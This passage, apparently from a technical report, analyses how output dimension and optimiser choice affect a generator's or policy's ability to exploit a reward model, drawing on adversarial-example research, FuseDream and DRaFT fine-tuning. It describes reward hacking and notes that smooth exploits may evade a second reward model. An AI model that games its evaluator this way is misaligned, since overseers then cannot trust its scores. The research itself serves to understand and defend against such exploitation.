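| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 1.3-fold |

All three results lie between no decrease and a 39-fold decrease. For Food-30, the typical change per pixel value shrank from about 4.5 to about 1.9 steps on the 8-bit scale. Larger images were easier to attack, but the effect was weaker than the √d rule predicts.

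The most robust network was not always the same one. On VegSeed, it was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the three larger sizes. The fall for the ResNet-50 alone is about 6-fold, so much of the 15-fold fall comes from one unusually robust network at the smallest size. On ResynthDB, the most robust network changed twice. Only Food-30 compares a single design across sizes.

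The pattern is less regular within individual designs. The next table shows how much the mean squared change fell between 64 and 400 pixels.

| Network | Food-30, undefended | Food-30, adversarially trained | ResynthDB, undefended | ResynthDB, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28-fold | 14-fold | 92-fold | 342-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 8-fold | 6-fold | 132-fold | 235-fold |
| EfficientNet | 14-fold | 13-fold | 8-fold | 23-fold |
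| CLIP encoder | 7-fold | 5-fold | 26-fold | 26-fold |

For two undefended networks on ResynthDB, MobileNet and ResNet-50, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them fell by much more than 39-fold as image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The L2 length of the change was therefore shorter for the larger images, which dimension alone does not predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may have a stronger effect when a classifier relies on weak cues. The traces that identify an image generator may lie in fine detail that shrinking destroys, so the network for large images may have learned to respond to very faint patterns.

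Adversarial training made little difference to the trend on Food-30, except that it halved the fall for MobileNet. On ResynthDB it made the fall steeper for three of the four designs. These results look very different from those on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where the dependence on dimension disappeared. One reason may be that copied pixels are redundant, so a network can average them without losing information. The training methods also differed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used an attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, so their networks trained mostly on barely successful attacks, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a fixed attack budget and raised it until the trend vanished.

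In the CLIP rows, the classifier resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before encoding it. The encoder always receives 150,528 numbers, so the size of its input cannot explain why the mean squared change still fell 7-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not state whether their attack altered the picture before or after the resizing. If it came after, the number of values under attack was constant, and the fall must come from the pictures themselves, which are blurred when enlarged from 64 pixels and sharp when reduced from 400. If it came before, an attack on a 64-pixel picture could make only smooth changes to the resized picture, while an attack on a 400-pixel picture could also make fine ones. A reward model that resizes its images like this would receive no more numbers from a larger generated picture.

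### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation. They argue that ordinary scores grow along with the attack's gain. They also point out that the change needed to make a linear classifier confuse 3s and 7s has a recognisable shape, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is much smaller and looks like noise. If linearity were the whole cause, linear classifiers should not be so much harder to fool.

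Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Imagine that all real images lie on a flat sheet of paper, with 3s on the left half and 7s on the right. The classifier's boundary is a wall that crosses the sheet along the middle. The wall can stand upright or lean until it almost touches the paper. Either way, it meets the paper along the same line, so the labels of real images don't change. But when the wall leans, an image far from the line can cross the boundary by moving a short distance off the paper.

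Tanay and Griffin calculate how little such a tilt changes a classifier's labels. If the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the decision boundary along the second direction from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. If the data have no variance in the second direction, the same tilt changes no labels, but it shrinks the distance from each image to the boundary about 6-fold.

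Overfitting can cause the tilt. In one experiment, Tanay and Griffin took their images with a black or white right half and replaced 5% of them with pure noise. They trained a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, with and without a penalty on large weights (regularisation). With the penalty, the weights pointed within 3° of the direction between the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weights pointed 87° away from that direction. Faint, noise-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet then fooled this linear classifier. With handwritten 3s and 7s, the angle rose from 4° under the strongest penalty to 83° under the weakest. The error rate on test digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

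On this account, a larger input is dangerous only if it adds directions in which the data hardly vary. Larger photographs add such directions because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Copied pixels add directions with no variation, since the difference between two copies is always zero. When a linear classifier learns by gradient steps, each update to its weights is a weighted sum of training images, so the weights keep their random starting values along the directions that copying adds. Something similar may have happened in the enlarged CIFAR-10 networks, whose gradients still grew as √d after training until PGD training penalized large gradients.

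Boundary tilting and the linear argument are partly compatible. The linear argument gives the change in score for a given gradient, while boundary tilting offers a reason why the gradient points in a useless direction. If true quality lay along the line between the class averages, a step along weights 83° away from that line would raise quality by only about 0.12 for every unit of score.

Regularisation is not always an easy remedy. Tanay and Griffin found that their penalty worked only when the classifier operated directly on pixel values. When they first rescaled the data so that every direction varied equally, the classifier misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, but changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. This could matter for a reward model that consists of a small network on top of an image encoder, because a penalty on the small network's weights does not directly limit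 how strongly the score responds to the pixels.

### Input dimension and data dimension

The input dimension is the number of values a network receives. The data dimension is the number of independent directions in which real examples vary, and it can be much smaller. CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels have an input dimension of 196,608 but vary in at most 3,072 independent directions.

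Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish on-manifold attacks, which stay among realistic images and make changes a person can see, from off-manifold attacks, which leave the realistic images and make changes a person cannot see. They prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks with ordinary training, a larger gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions does not affect accuracy on the usual kind of data but makes the network more vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. The enlarged CIFAR-10 networks fit this description, with the same accuracy at every size and more vulnerability at the larger ones.

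The result covers only shallow networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) mentions other proofs that trained networks have adversarial examples, but these are also for two-layer networks. For deeper trained networks, the evidence is mostly experimental.

If vulnerability depends on the gap between input dimension and data dimension, the number of values in an output may be a poor guide to how easily a generator or policy can exploit an evaluator. The space of images has a huge number of directions that no real photograph uses, but a robot's action space may have none. For example, if the stored actions for the cheetah vary along all six torques, the data dimension equals the input dimension and the gap is zero.

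### Concentration of measure

Another group of explanations relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space and assumes nothing about the network. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, describe a concentrated space as one where any region holding a modest share of the points, say 1%, lies close to almost all the others, say 99%.

A sphere is the standard example. Take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, choose any half of it, and add every point within a distance ε along the surface. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known result that the enlarged region covers at least this share of the sphere:

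1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the share is at least 99.6%. With n = 6, the formula guarantees only 39%, which is uninformative because the half already chosen is larger than that.

If a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the sphere, it assigns other labels to more than half. In high dimensions almost every point on the sphere lies close to the region with other labels, whatever the shape of the boundary. The classifier therefore either mislabels a typical member of the class or will mislabel it after a small change. The class must be spread out fairly evenly, because members concentrated in one tiny patch could all lie in the small share of the sphere that is not close to that region.

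Even on spheres, some of the vulnerability can come from the networks. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses a task in which a network must decide whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 would never err, and no change shorter than 0.15 could fool it. But *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that the task's creators found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust when the dimension was large. It also describes a different method that does produce a robust classifier for the spheres.

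Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images, treating them as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. They showed that if no class's density has too high a peak, adversarial examples are unavoidable under a limit on the L2 length of the change. A length of 10 is small for a large image, since the cube's longest diagonal is √n for an image with n pixel values. With a limit on each pixel, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for large n except in special cases, such as when a class takes up a very small part of the cube. It therefore offers little support for the linear argument, which relies on a limit on each coordinate.

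They also tested the role of dimension by copying pixels to enlarge the images in MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits. They proved that every classifier of the small digits is open to attack with a change of length ε if and only if every classifier of digits enlarged b-fold on each side is open to attack with a change of length bε. The larger digits need not be easier to attack because a classifier can average each b × b block, which shrinks a change of length bε in the large image to a length of at most ε in the small one. The change per pixel needed to defeat the best possible classifier therefore does not depend on image size.

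The experiments matched this. With ordinary training, the classifiers of larger digits were far easier to fool. With adversarial training, each doubling of image width, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, doubled the length of the change a classifier could withstand. The change per pixel was therefore the same at all three sizes, which agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for enlarged photographs.

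Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56×56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 numbers each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, because photographs vary in more ways and each class is more spread out.

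### Image classes fill very little of the space

The concentration theorems require classes that are spread out, but real images may not meet this condition. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its members inside a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localized". The proof takes a class that the classifier handles robustly and considers only the members that no small change can push across the boundary. These members lie in the classifier's region for that class, minus a strip along the boundary. In many dimensions, removing even a thin strip leaves very little volume.

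They measured localization by drawing a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the main directions of variation. This calculation needs more images than each image has pixel values, so they limited image sizes to between 32 and 96 pixels and produced at least 30,000 images per class through flips, rotations, crops and other alterations. The results suggest that classes become more localized as images get larger. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For Food-30 it fell from 0.44 to 0.10. Boxes around the whole datasets shrank in a similar way.

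Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then put these values into the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem guarantees something only if one exponent, π times the mean squared change, is larger than another, λ, a measure of localization equal to minus the logarithm of the typical side. Successful attacks typically had mean squared changes of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, which makes the first exponent about 0.0003 or less. Even the largest value for any network, 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, gives an exponent of only about 0.002. The lowest λ for any class was 0.66, about 300 times as large.

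The boxes came from altered copies of a few hundred real photographs per class, so the true classes probably extend further, but a modest correction could not close a gap of that size. The theorem therefore does not explain why the 192 networks became easier to fool. The measurement also does not show that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would have to lie far enough apart as well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally impossible to check for real images. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

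Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the data were not the cause of the growing vulnerability. Neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated at higher resolution, which makes image classes more sharply peaked and should make robust classification easier. The localization measurements support the first part of this argument. Since vulnerability rose anyway, they also make it more plausible that the problem lies in the trained networks.

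The main explanations make different predictions about images enlarged by copying pixels:

| Explanation | Cause of vulnerability | Ordinary training on enlarged images | Strong adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear argument | The gradient's L2 norm does not shrink as d grows | Vulnerability grows, roughly as √d | The growth stops if training shrinks the gradient |
| Boundary tilting | Weights point along directions in which the data hardly vary | Vulnerability can grow if nothing restrains those weights | The growth stops if training restrains them |
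| Concentration of measure | Classes are spread over much of the space | The best possible classifier is no easier to fool | Networks approach that classifier |

The experiments with copied pixels are consistent with both of the first two rows, so they don't distinguish between them. Concentration of measure is also consistent with the results, but only if the growth in vulnerability under ordinary training comes from poor training. Its main assumption fails for real photographs.

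### From a flipped label to a rising score

The linearity premise holds well for small changes to a classifier's input. The gradient premise holds for ordinary training on enlarged images, but strong adversarial training can break it there. Real photographs give weaker support. In the most robust networks for each dataset, the typical change per input number needed to fool the network shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 as image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels, while the √d rule predicts 6.25. Engineers do not usually train reward models to resist attacks, so the undefended networks are probably the better comparison, but their results varied widely.

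A classifier's label flips when another class's score overtakes that of the correct class. To cause this, the input must move roughly the gap between the two scores divided by the L2 norm of that gap's gradient. A network can therefore become easier to fool because its gradient has grown or because its scores have moved closer together. The attack measurements do not separate these causes, and only the gradient affects how quickly an evaluator's score rises.

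The gradient norms that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured have a related limitation, because they come from the classification loss and not from a score. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the gap between the two scores multiplied by the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. A picture classified correctly with 99% confidence therefore contributes only 1% of the gap's gradient. A change in confidence can raise or lower the measured norm even when the scores respond to the pixels exactly as before.

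An attack on an evaluator also has to raise one particular score, whereas most of the attacks described above succeed with any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a closer match, targeted attacks, which must produce a label chosen in advance, on the most robust networks. On average, a targeted attack needed a mean squared change 2 to 4 times as large as an untargeted one, or a change at most twice as long. For targeted attacks too, the required mean squared change fell as size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, by a factor of 26 on VegSeed, 8 on Food-30 and 19 on ResynthDB.

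Even a targeted attack ends when the label changes, but a generator can keep following the gradient for thousands of steps, far beyond the distances at which these experiments checked linearity. The experiments also used inputs with many more dimensions than robot actions have. Their smallest images, the 28-by-28-pixel digits, have 784 numbers, about 20 times as many as the dog's action, the largest action in the earlier table of outputs.

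## Which dimension counts when a generator or policy is trained

The attacks on image classifiers changed each pixel value directly. Training a generator or policy instead changes its parameters, which many output numbers share. Some changes to the output may therefore be impossible, which would break the third premise of the linear argument. The fourth premise is a limit on each coordinate, and whether it holds depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

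### One training step

Let J be the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, with one row for each output number and one column for each parameter. Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. If g is the reward gradient and η the learning rate, the chain rule gives Jᵀg as the gradient for the parameters, and plain gradient ascent changes the parameters by ηJᵀg. For a small step, the output then moves by J times this change:

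change in output = η J Jᵀg

The score rises by the sum of the products of g with the change in the output:

rise in score = η gᵀJJᵀg = η‖Jᵀg‖²

In the earlier example of a policy with two torques, θ and 2θ, J is the column (1, 2), and the formula gives the same rise as before, 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. An attacker who could set the torques independently would raise the first and lower the second, but training can only move the pair along (1, 2).

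For any J, there are perpendicular directions in the output space along which JJᵀ multiplies the gradient by a number, λ. The output can't move along directions with λ = 0, and along the others a larger λ means faster change. The number of directions with λ above zero is the reachable dimension, k, which can't exceed the output dimension d or the number of parameters.

For a policy, k usually equals d, because the last layer of the network typically adds an adjustable constant to each output number. Training can therefore shift each of the cheetah's six torques separately. For an image generator, k can be far below d.

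### Outputs that share parameters

A training step that improves the score of one image also changes the other images, because the same parameters produce them all. In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) modeled this coupling for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator using gradients from a discriminator, an evaluator that is itself learning to tell generated outputs from real ones. In their equations, each output moves in response to the discriminator's gradients at every output in the batch. For very wide generators, they approximate the coupling with two numbers, one that weights the output's own gradient and one that weights the gradient at any other output. In this approximation, the coordinates within an output move independently, so the output can move in every dimension.

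A test of the approximation used 2,000 points in a plane and a target made of eight small clusters. When each point followed only its own gradient, the points spread over all eight clusters. When each point also followed the gradients at all the other points, with each of those weighted a fifth as much as its own, the points stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

With these numbers, the other 1,999 gradients together outweigh a point's own by about 400 to 1 if they all point the same way, but only by about 9 to 1 if their directions are random. Training shared parameters therefore favours exploiting evaluator flaws that affect many outputs. If a reward model overrates saturated colours, its gradients for different images point in similar directions and add up. A noise pattern that raises the score of a single image contributes little to the shared update. This makes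 training through an evaluator more like searching for a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs.

### Reaching k of d directions

Suppose a linear generator produces x = x₀ + Uz, where z is a list of k adjustable numbers and U has k perpendicular columns of length 1 in random directions. As in the earlier worked example, let the reward gradient have an L2 norm of 1. Fix the root-mean-square change of the output, ρ, which is the square root of the average squared change per number. The L2 norm of the change is then ρ√d.

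If training could move the output in any direction, it would do best to move along g, and the score would rise by ρ√d. With limited reach, the best direction is the part of g that lies within the reachable directions. A random set of k directions out of d contains on average a share k/d of the squared length of g, so this part has a length of about √(k/d). The gain is

ρ√d × √(k/d) = ρ√k

The output dimension cancels out. The √d rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is the special case of this formula with k = d, apart from the factor of 0.8 that comes from a limit on each coordinate.

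BigGAN, an image GAN, is a realistic example. The version studied in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) turns a code of 256 numbers, 128 for noise and 128 for the type of object, into an image. An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 numbers. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) reports the derivatives of the image with respect to the noise numbers alone as a table of 128 × 196,608 entries.

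The square root of 256 is 16, and the square root of 196,608 is about 443. If every number may change by 1% of its standard deviation, the score can rise by 0.16 within the code's reach and by 4.4 with full reach. A gain of 1 requires changing each pixel value by about 6% of its standard deviation through the code, compared with 0.2% with full reach. For the cheetah, √6 ≈ 2.4, so the same gain requires a change of 41%.

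Trained classifiers follow the random-reach formula closely. Fawzi and colleagues searched random subspaces for the shortest perturbation that changed a classifier's label, using four combinations of network and dataset and 1,000 images for each. The average length was within 10% of the formula's prediction, even when the subspace had one hundredth of the input's dimensions. For linear classifiers, they proved that the formula is accurate to within a factor of 0.8 to 1.3 once the subspace has at least 250 dimensions. BigGAN's code just meets this condition, but it has only one dimension for every 768 in the input, a smaller share than the experiments tested.

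In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They let the attack change only a random k of the d input values of a ResNet-50 classifier. Under an L2 limit of ε, the success rates for different values of k lay on almost the same curve when plotted against ε√(k/d), which matches the formula above. Under a per-coordinate limit, they had to be plotted against εk/d, because the values that can change can't move further to make up for the frozen ones. Each number in a generator's code changes the whole picture, so the square-root rule is the better guide for a generator. Success fell sharply only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the values. Godfrey and colleagues tested only random subspaces and image classifiers, and they note that specially chosen subspaces can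 be more damaging.

### When the reachable directions are not random

For any set of reachable directions, the best gain is ρ√d × a, where a is the length of the part of the reward gradient that lies within reach. With k random directions, a is √(k/d), which is 0.036 in the BigGAN example. If the gradient lies entirely within reach, a is 1 and the gain is 443ρ, as high as with full reach. This can happen with a single reachable direction if it is parallel to the gradient. If all the reachable directions are perpendicular to the gradient, the gain is zero. The reachable dimension alone therefore sets no useful upper limit on the gain.

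*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a corresponding result for classifiers. The share of inputs that an attacker can fool within a small subspace depends on how well the subspace lines up with the classifier's gradients and how close the inputs are to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues restricted changes to a photograph to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions, a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the photograph. An invisible combination of these words changed the classifier's label to "pineapple".

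A trained image generator isn't random either, since most of the changes it produces also occur between realistic images. A reward model has learned from realistic images too, so it probably responds more strongly to these changes than to random ones, which makes *a* larger. But the reward model also had examples of these changes to learn from, so more of the gain should reflect real quality. If Tanay and Griffin are right that the useless part of a gradient points where the data hardly vary, a generator confined to realistic images can't benefit from much of it. The generator can still exploit the reward model's errors about realistic changes, such as a preference for ever stronger colours.

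### Plain and normalised steps

If the optimiser adjusts the output numbers directly, JJᵀ leaves the gradient unchanged. A plain gradient step then raises the score by η whatever the output dimension, as in the linear argument. A per-coordinate normalised step, like that of the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by η and raises the score by about 0.8η√d, which is 2η for the cheetah and 354η for the BigGAN image. The fourth premise therefore holds for normalised steps on the output but not for plain gradient ascent.

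Most engineers use Adam, an optimiser that normalises each parameter's update separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is +1 or −1 for every parameter, so each parameter moves by the learning rate η however small its gradient is. Later, a parameter with a steady gradient keeps moving by about η per step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less.

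The first step of Adam changes the parameters by η sign(Jᵀg), so the score rises by η‖Jᵀg‖₁, where the L1 norm is taken over the parameters. This equals the L1 norm of the reward gradient, which grows as √d, only when the parameters are the output numbers themselves. The table gives the first step for the BigGAN-sized image. In the pixel rows, the parameters can move the image in every direction, and in the code rows, they can move it only in 256 random, equally strong directions.

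| What the optimiser adjusts | Rule | Typical change per pixel value | Rise in score | Rise divided by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | Plain | 0.0023η | η | 443 |
| Pixel values | Adam | η | 354η | 354 |
| Code of 256 numbers | Plain | 0.00008η | 0.0013η | 16 |
| Code of 256 numbers | Adam | 0.036η | 0.46η | 13 |

Adam makes the first step about 354 times as effective in both cases, because it compensates for the individual derivatives being small. If "fast" means few training steps at a given learning rate, Adam therefore restores the effect of output dimension. But engineers tune the learning rate for each task, which can hide this difference. Adam hardly changes the last column, the gain for a given change in the picture, because the output can still move only in the directions that J allows. A step that changes all parameters by the same amount is also slightly less efficient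 than one along the gradient.

Adam can also change which directions dominate. If some code numbers affect the image much less than others, a plain gradient step barely moves them, while Adam moves them as far as the rest.

### What narrows reach in practice

The clearest limit on the outputs a generator can reach is its latent code, and the effective number of dimensions can be much smaller than the code's length. Wang and Ponce measured how strongly each direction in a GAN's code changes the image, using a network-based measure of how different two pictures look. For BigGAN, 10 of the 256 directions account for 99% of the total strength, and 53 account for 99.9%. For a StyleGAN2 model that generates faces, 7 of 512 directions account for 99%. Using plain pixel differences instead gave nearly the same results in the three GANs they checked.

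If the reward gradient has no special relation to these directions, plain gradient ascent on BigGAN's code gets about 99% of its rise in score from 10 directions. For a fixed change in the picture, the gain is then at most about 3ρ, close to the cheetah's 2.4ρ. The strongest directions in the noise part of the code change the position of an animal's head, its size and its distance from the camera. When Wang and Ponce moved the code along the weakest directions, more than half of the people in a viewing test saw no change. An optimiser can still use these weak directions if it can move the code far enough.

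Image decoders also reduce the number of dimensions training can reach. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns 16,384 numbers into 786,432, so training that leaves the decoder fixed can move any given image in at most 1/48 of the independent directions in pixel space. If those directions were random, the gain in the evaluator's score from a change of fixed size would be about 7 times smaller.

Convolutional networks also make some directions much easier to reach than others. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) shows that a two-layer generator's main output directions are approximately waves. When the network's filters are wide, the slow waves, which correspond to broad, smooth changes in a picture, get more weight. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that a convolutional network trained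 to reproduce a single picture fits the smooth parts before the fine detail. Both works concern training a network's weights, so they support the point about decoders only indirectly.

The evaluator can be a bottleneck too. If it shrinks large pictures before scoring them, its score has no gradient for any detail that the shrinking removes.

A low-rank weight update does not necessarily limit changes in a single image to a few dimensions. Engineers often keep a layer's weight matrix fixed and train two thin matrices whose product, BA, is added to it. For a layer with 320 inputs and 320 outputs, a rank-4 update has 2,560 trainable numbers, compared with 102,400 in the full matrix. If the layer acts on each of the 4,096 positions in a 64 × 64 grid, the update can change its output at each position only by a mixture of the four columns of B. But the mixture can differ between positions, and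 later layers combine the changes. Seven such updates have 17,920 trainable numbers, more than the 16,384 in the latent, so k for a single image could still equal d. The restriction matters more across images, because every prompt uses the same few columns.

Penalties for leaving the original model limit how far the output can move but don't change which directions it can move in. Suppose training maximises the score minus c times the squared L2 length of the change. If the output can move in any direction, the best change is g/(2c), and the score rises by 1/(2c) at every output dimension. If the penalty instead averages the squared change over the d output numbers, the best change is d times as long and the score rises by d/(2c). If the output can move only along k random directions, the score rises by k/(2cd) with the summed penalty and k/(2c) with the averaged one. The effect of dimension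 therefore depends on whether the penalty sums or averages the squared changes, unless c is adjusted to compensate.

### The FuseDream experiments

A direct test is to optimise a GAN's input code against an evaluator and see whether the image improves. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) did this with BigGAN and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two lists of features, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. *FuseDream* kept both networks fixed and adjusted only the code.

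A single fast gradient sign step on the pixels of a photograph produced an almost identical picture with a much higher CLIP score. Adam was then used to optimise a code that initially produced a dog, to raise the score for the text "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog and changed only slightly in colour.

The result shows that exploitation can survive a reduction from 196,608 output numbers to a few hundred code numbers, but it doesn't show that the √k rule is wrong. If the code's directions are random, the rule predicts that gaining one standard deviation takes a change of about 6% per pixel value, and a slight shift in colour could be that large. The code's directions may also have lined up with CLIP's gradient better than random ones would. Liu and colleagues also attribute the failure to the optimiser getting stuck in a local maximum near its starting point.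 The dog is one illustrative example, and they do not report how often the failure occurred.

Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the CLIP score over random alterations of the picture, which shift it, resize it, change its colours or cut out a patch. With AugCLIP, the same optimisation quickly turned the dog into a white cat. It also raised the ordinary CLIP score by a similar amount, whereas optimising the ordinary score had not raised AugCLIP in the same way.

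Averaging over altered copies changes the gradient but not k. Suppose the gradient of one copy has a norm of 1, with a part of length 0.3 that all copies share and a part of length 0.95 that is unrelated from copy to copy. Averaging over 100 copies leaves the shared part at 0.3 and shrinks the rest to about 0.095, so the cosine between the gradient and the shared part rises from 0.3 to 0.95. The shared part need not reflect real quality, but it can't depend on the exact position or colour of single pixels.

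FuseDream also shows why the number of parameters is a poor measure of the reachable dimension. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 random codes, kept up to 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and optimised a weighted sum of them, adjusting both the codes and the weights. With ten codes of 256 numbers each, the optimiser adjusts 2,570 numbers. The weighted sum is still a single code of 256 numbers, so the reachable dimension is the same as with one code. The extra numbers help the optimiser move quickly between distant codes.

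Liu and colleagues also generated pictures for 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested whether a retrieval model could pick the right caption for each picture from 100, using CLIP and a separate retrieval model. BigSleep is an earlier program that maximises the CLIP score through BigGAN, and DM-GAN is a generator whose training used the separate retrieval model.

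| Pictures | Right caption according to CLIP | Right caption according to the separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, ten codes | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |

BigSleep and DM-GAN each do better than real photographs on the evaluator that guided them and worse on the other one, which suggests that both exploited their evaluator. FuseDream falls short by much less on the evaluator that didn't guide it. But it also chooses its starting codes differently from BigSleep, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from averaging its score over altered copies.

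### Optimising pixels and optimising latents

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) shows what can happen when an optimiser is free to change every pixel to raise a CLIP score. Optimising a change to the pixels to match the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" produced what looked like pure noise. Adding random noise to the pixels during optimisation produced faint structure. Using random shifts and building the change from several resolutions produced a picture that people could interpret.

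*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) uses the same kind of multi-resolution change, building an image as a sum of versions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimising them all together. Every pixel can still move separately because the full-size version is included, so k equals d, but some directions now move faster than others. For example, one colour channel has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixel values, and the optimiser could adjust one number for each pixel plus a single number that brightens the whole picture. A typical derivative for one pixel is 1/224. If the signs are random, the derivative for the shared number is the sum of all 50,176 and has a typical size of 1. A plain gradient step of size η therefore raises the score by about η through the pixels and by about η through the shared number, but the shared number changes the picture by an L2 length of 224η and the separate pixels by only η.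 As a result, the score can no longer rise without a visible change. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports that its images have the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural images.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, compared pixel and latent optimisation for attacks on classifiers. They encoded 1,000 ImageNet pictures with Stable Diffusion's encoder. At 256 × 256 pixels, the latent has 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, one for every 48 pixel values. They used Adam to adjust the latent until the decoded picture fooled a classifier, averaging over random resizing and cropping and penalising pixel changes above 16/255 of the range. They targeted three classifiers, and the attack fooled the targeted classifier on every picture in each case. Limiting the attack to one dimension for every 48 in pixel space therefore did not protect the classifiers against pixel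 changes of this size.

The latent attack changed the pictures smoothly, whereas attacks on pixels tend to produce fine, noise-like texture. It also transferred better, meaning that pictures made to fool one network more often fooled others. Pictures made by attacking a ResNet-50 also fooled four transformer networks, which have a different design, 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best competing method. Against other convolutional networks, one of the pixel-based methods did slightly better. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) also used multi-resolution optimisation, with random shifts and noise, because its earlier optimised images transferred poorly.

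Averaging over altered copies thus produced a cat in FuseDream and a more robust attack by Shaar and colleagues. In both cases, it removed changes that depend on exact pixel positions. FuseDream set no limit on how far the picture could change, so a recognizable picture of a cat was a possible solution. Shaar and colleagues kept each pixel close to its original value and rewarded a wrong label, so the only possible solutions were classifier errors.

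If generators behave the same way, exploitation through a decoder should produce smooth, broad changes that more than one evaluator overrates. Engineers who check a generator with a second reward model would then be less likely to notice the problem than if the generator had added pixel noise.

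## What happens when image generators are trained on reward gradients

Optimising a single picture changes only that picture, but training a generator through a reward model changes its pictures for every prompt, over thousands of updates. If the linear argument describes this process well, the score should climb while the pictures stay almost the same. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way against several reward models, using a method they call Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT).

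### How DRaFT passes the gradient back

Passing the reward gradient back through the decoder and all 50 denoising steps normally requires keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Clark and colleagues store only the latent at the start of each step and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. This takes longer but needs much less memory.

The versions of the method differ in K, the number of denoising steps that the backward pass covers. DRaFT-50 covers all of them, and DRaFT-1 covers only the last. DRaFT-LV also covers only the last step, but it makes two copies of the finished latent, adds fresh noise to each, denoises each in one step, and adds their gradients to the original gradient. The summed gradient is less erratic and takes little extra computation.

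ReFL, an older method, stops at a random point among the last 20 denoising steps, predicts the clean image in a single step and scores that prediction. AlignProp also backpropagates through randomly chosen steps (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

Clark and colleagues trained most of these versions on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) for 10,000 updates and measured the average HPSv2 score on test prompts.

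| Version | HPSv2 score | Gain over the untrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 | |
| DRaFT-50 | 0.3033 | 0.034 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 | 0.074 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 | 0.081 |
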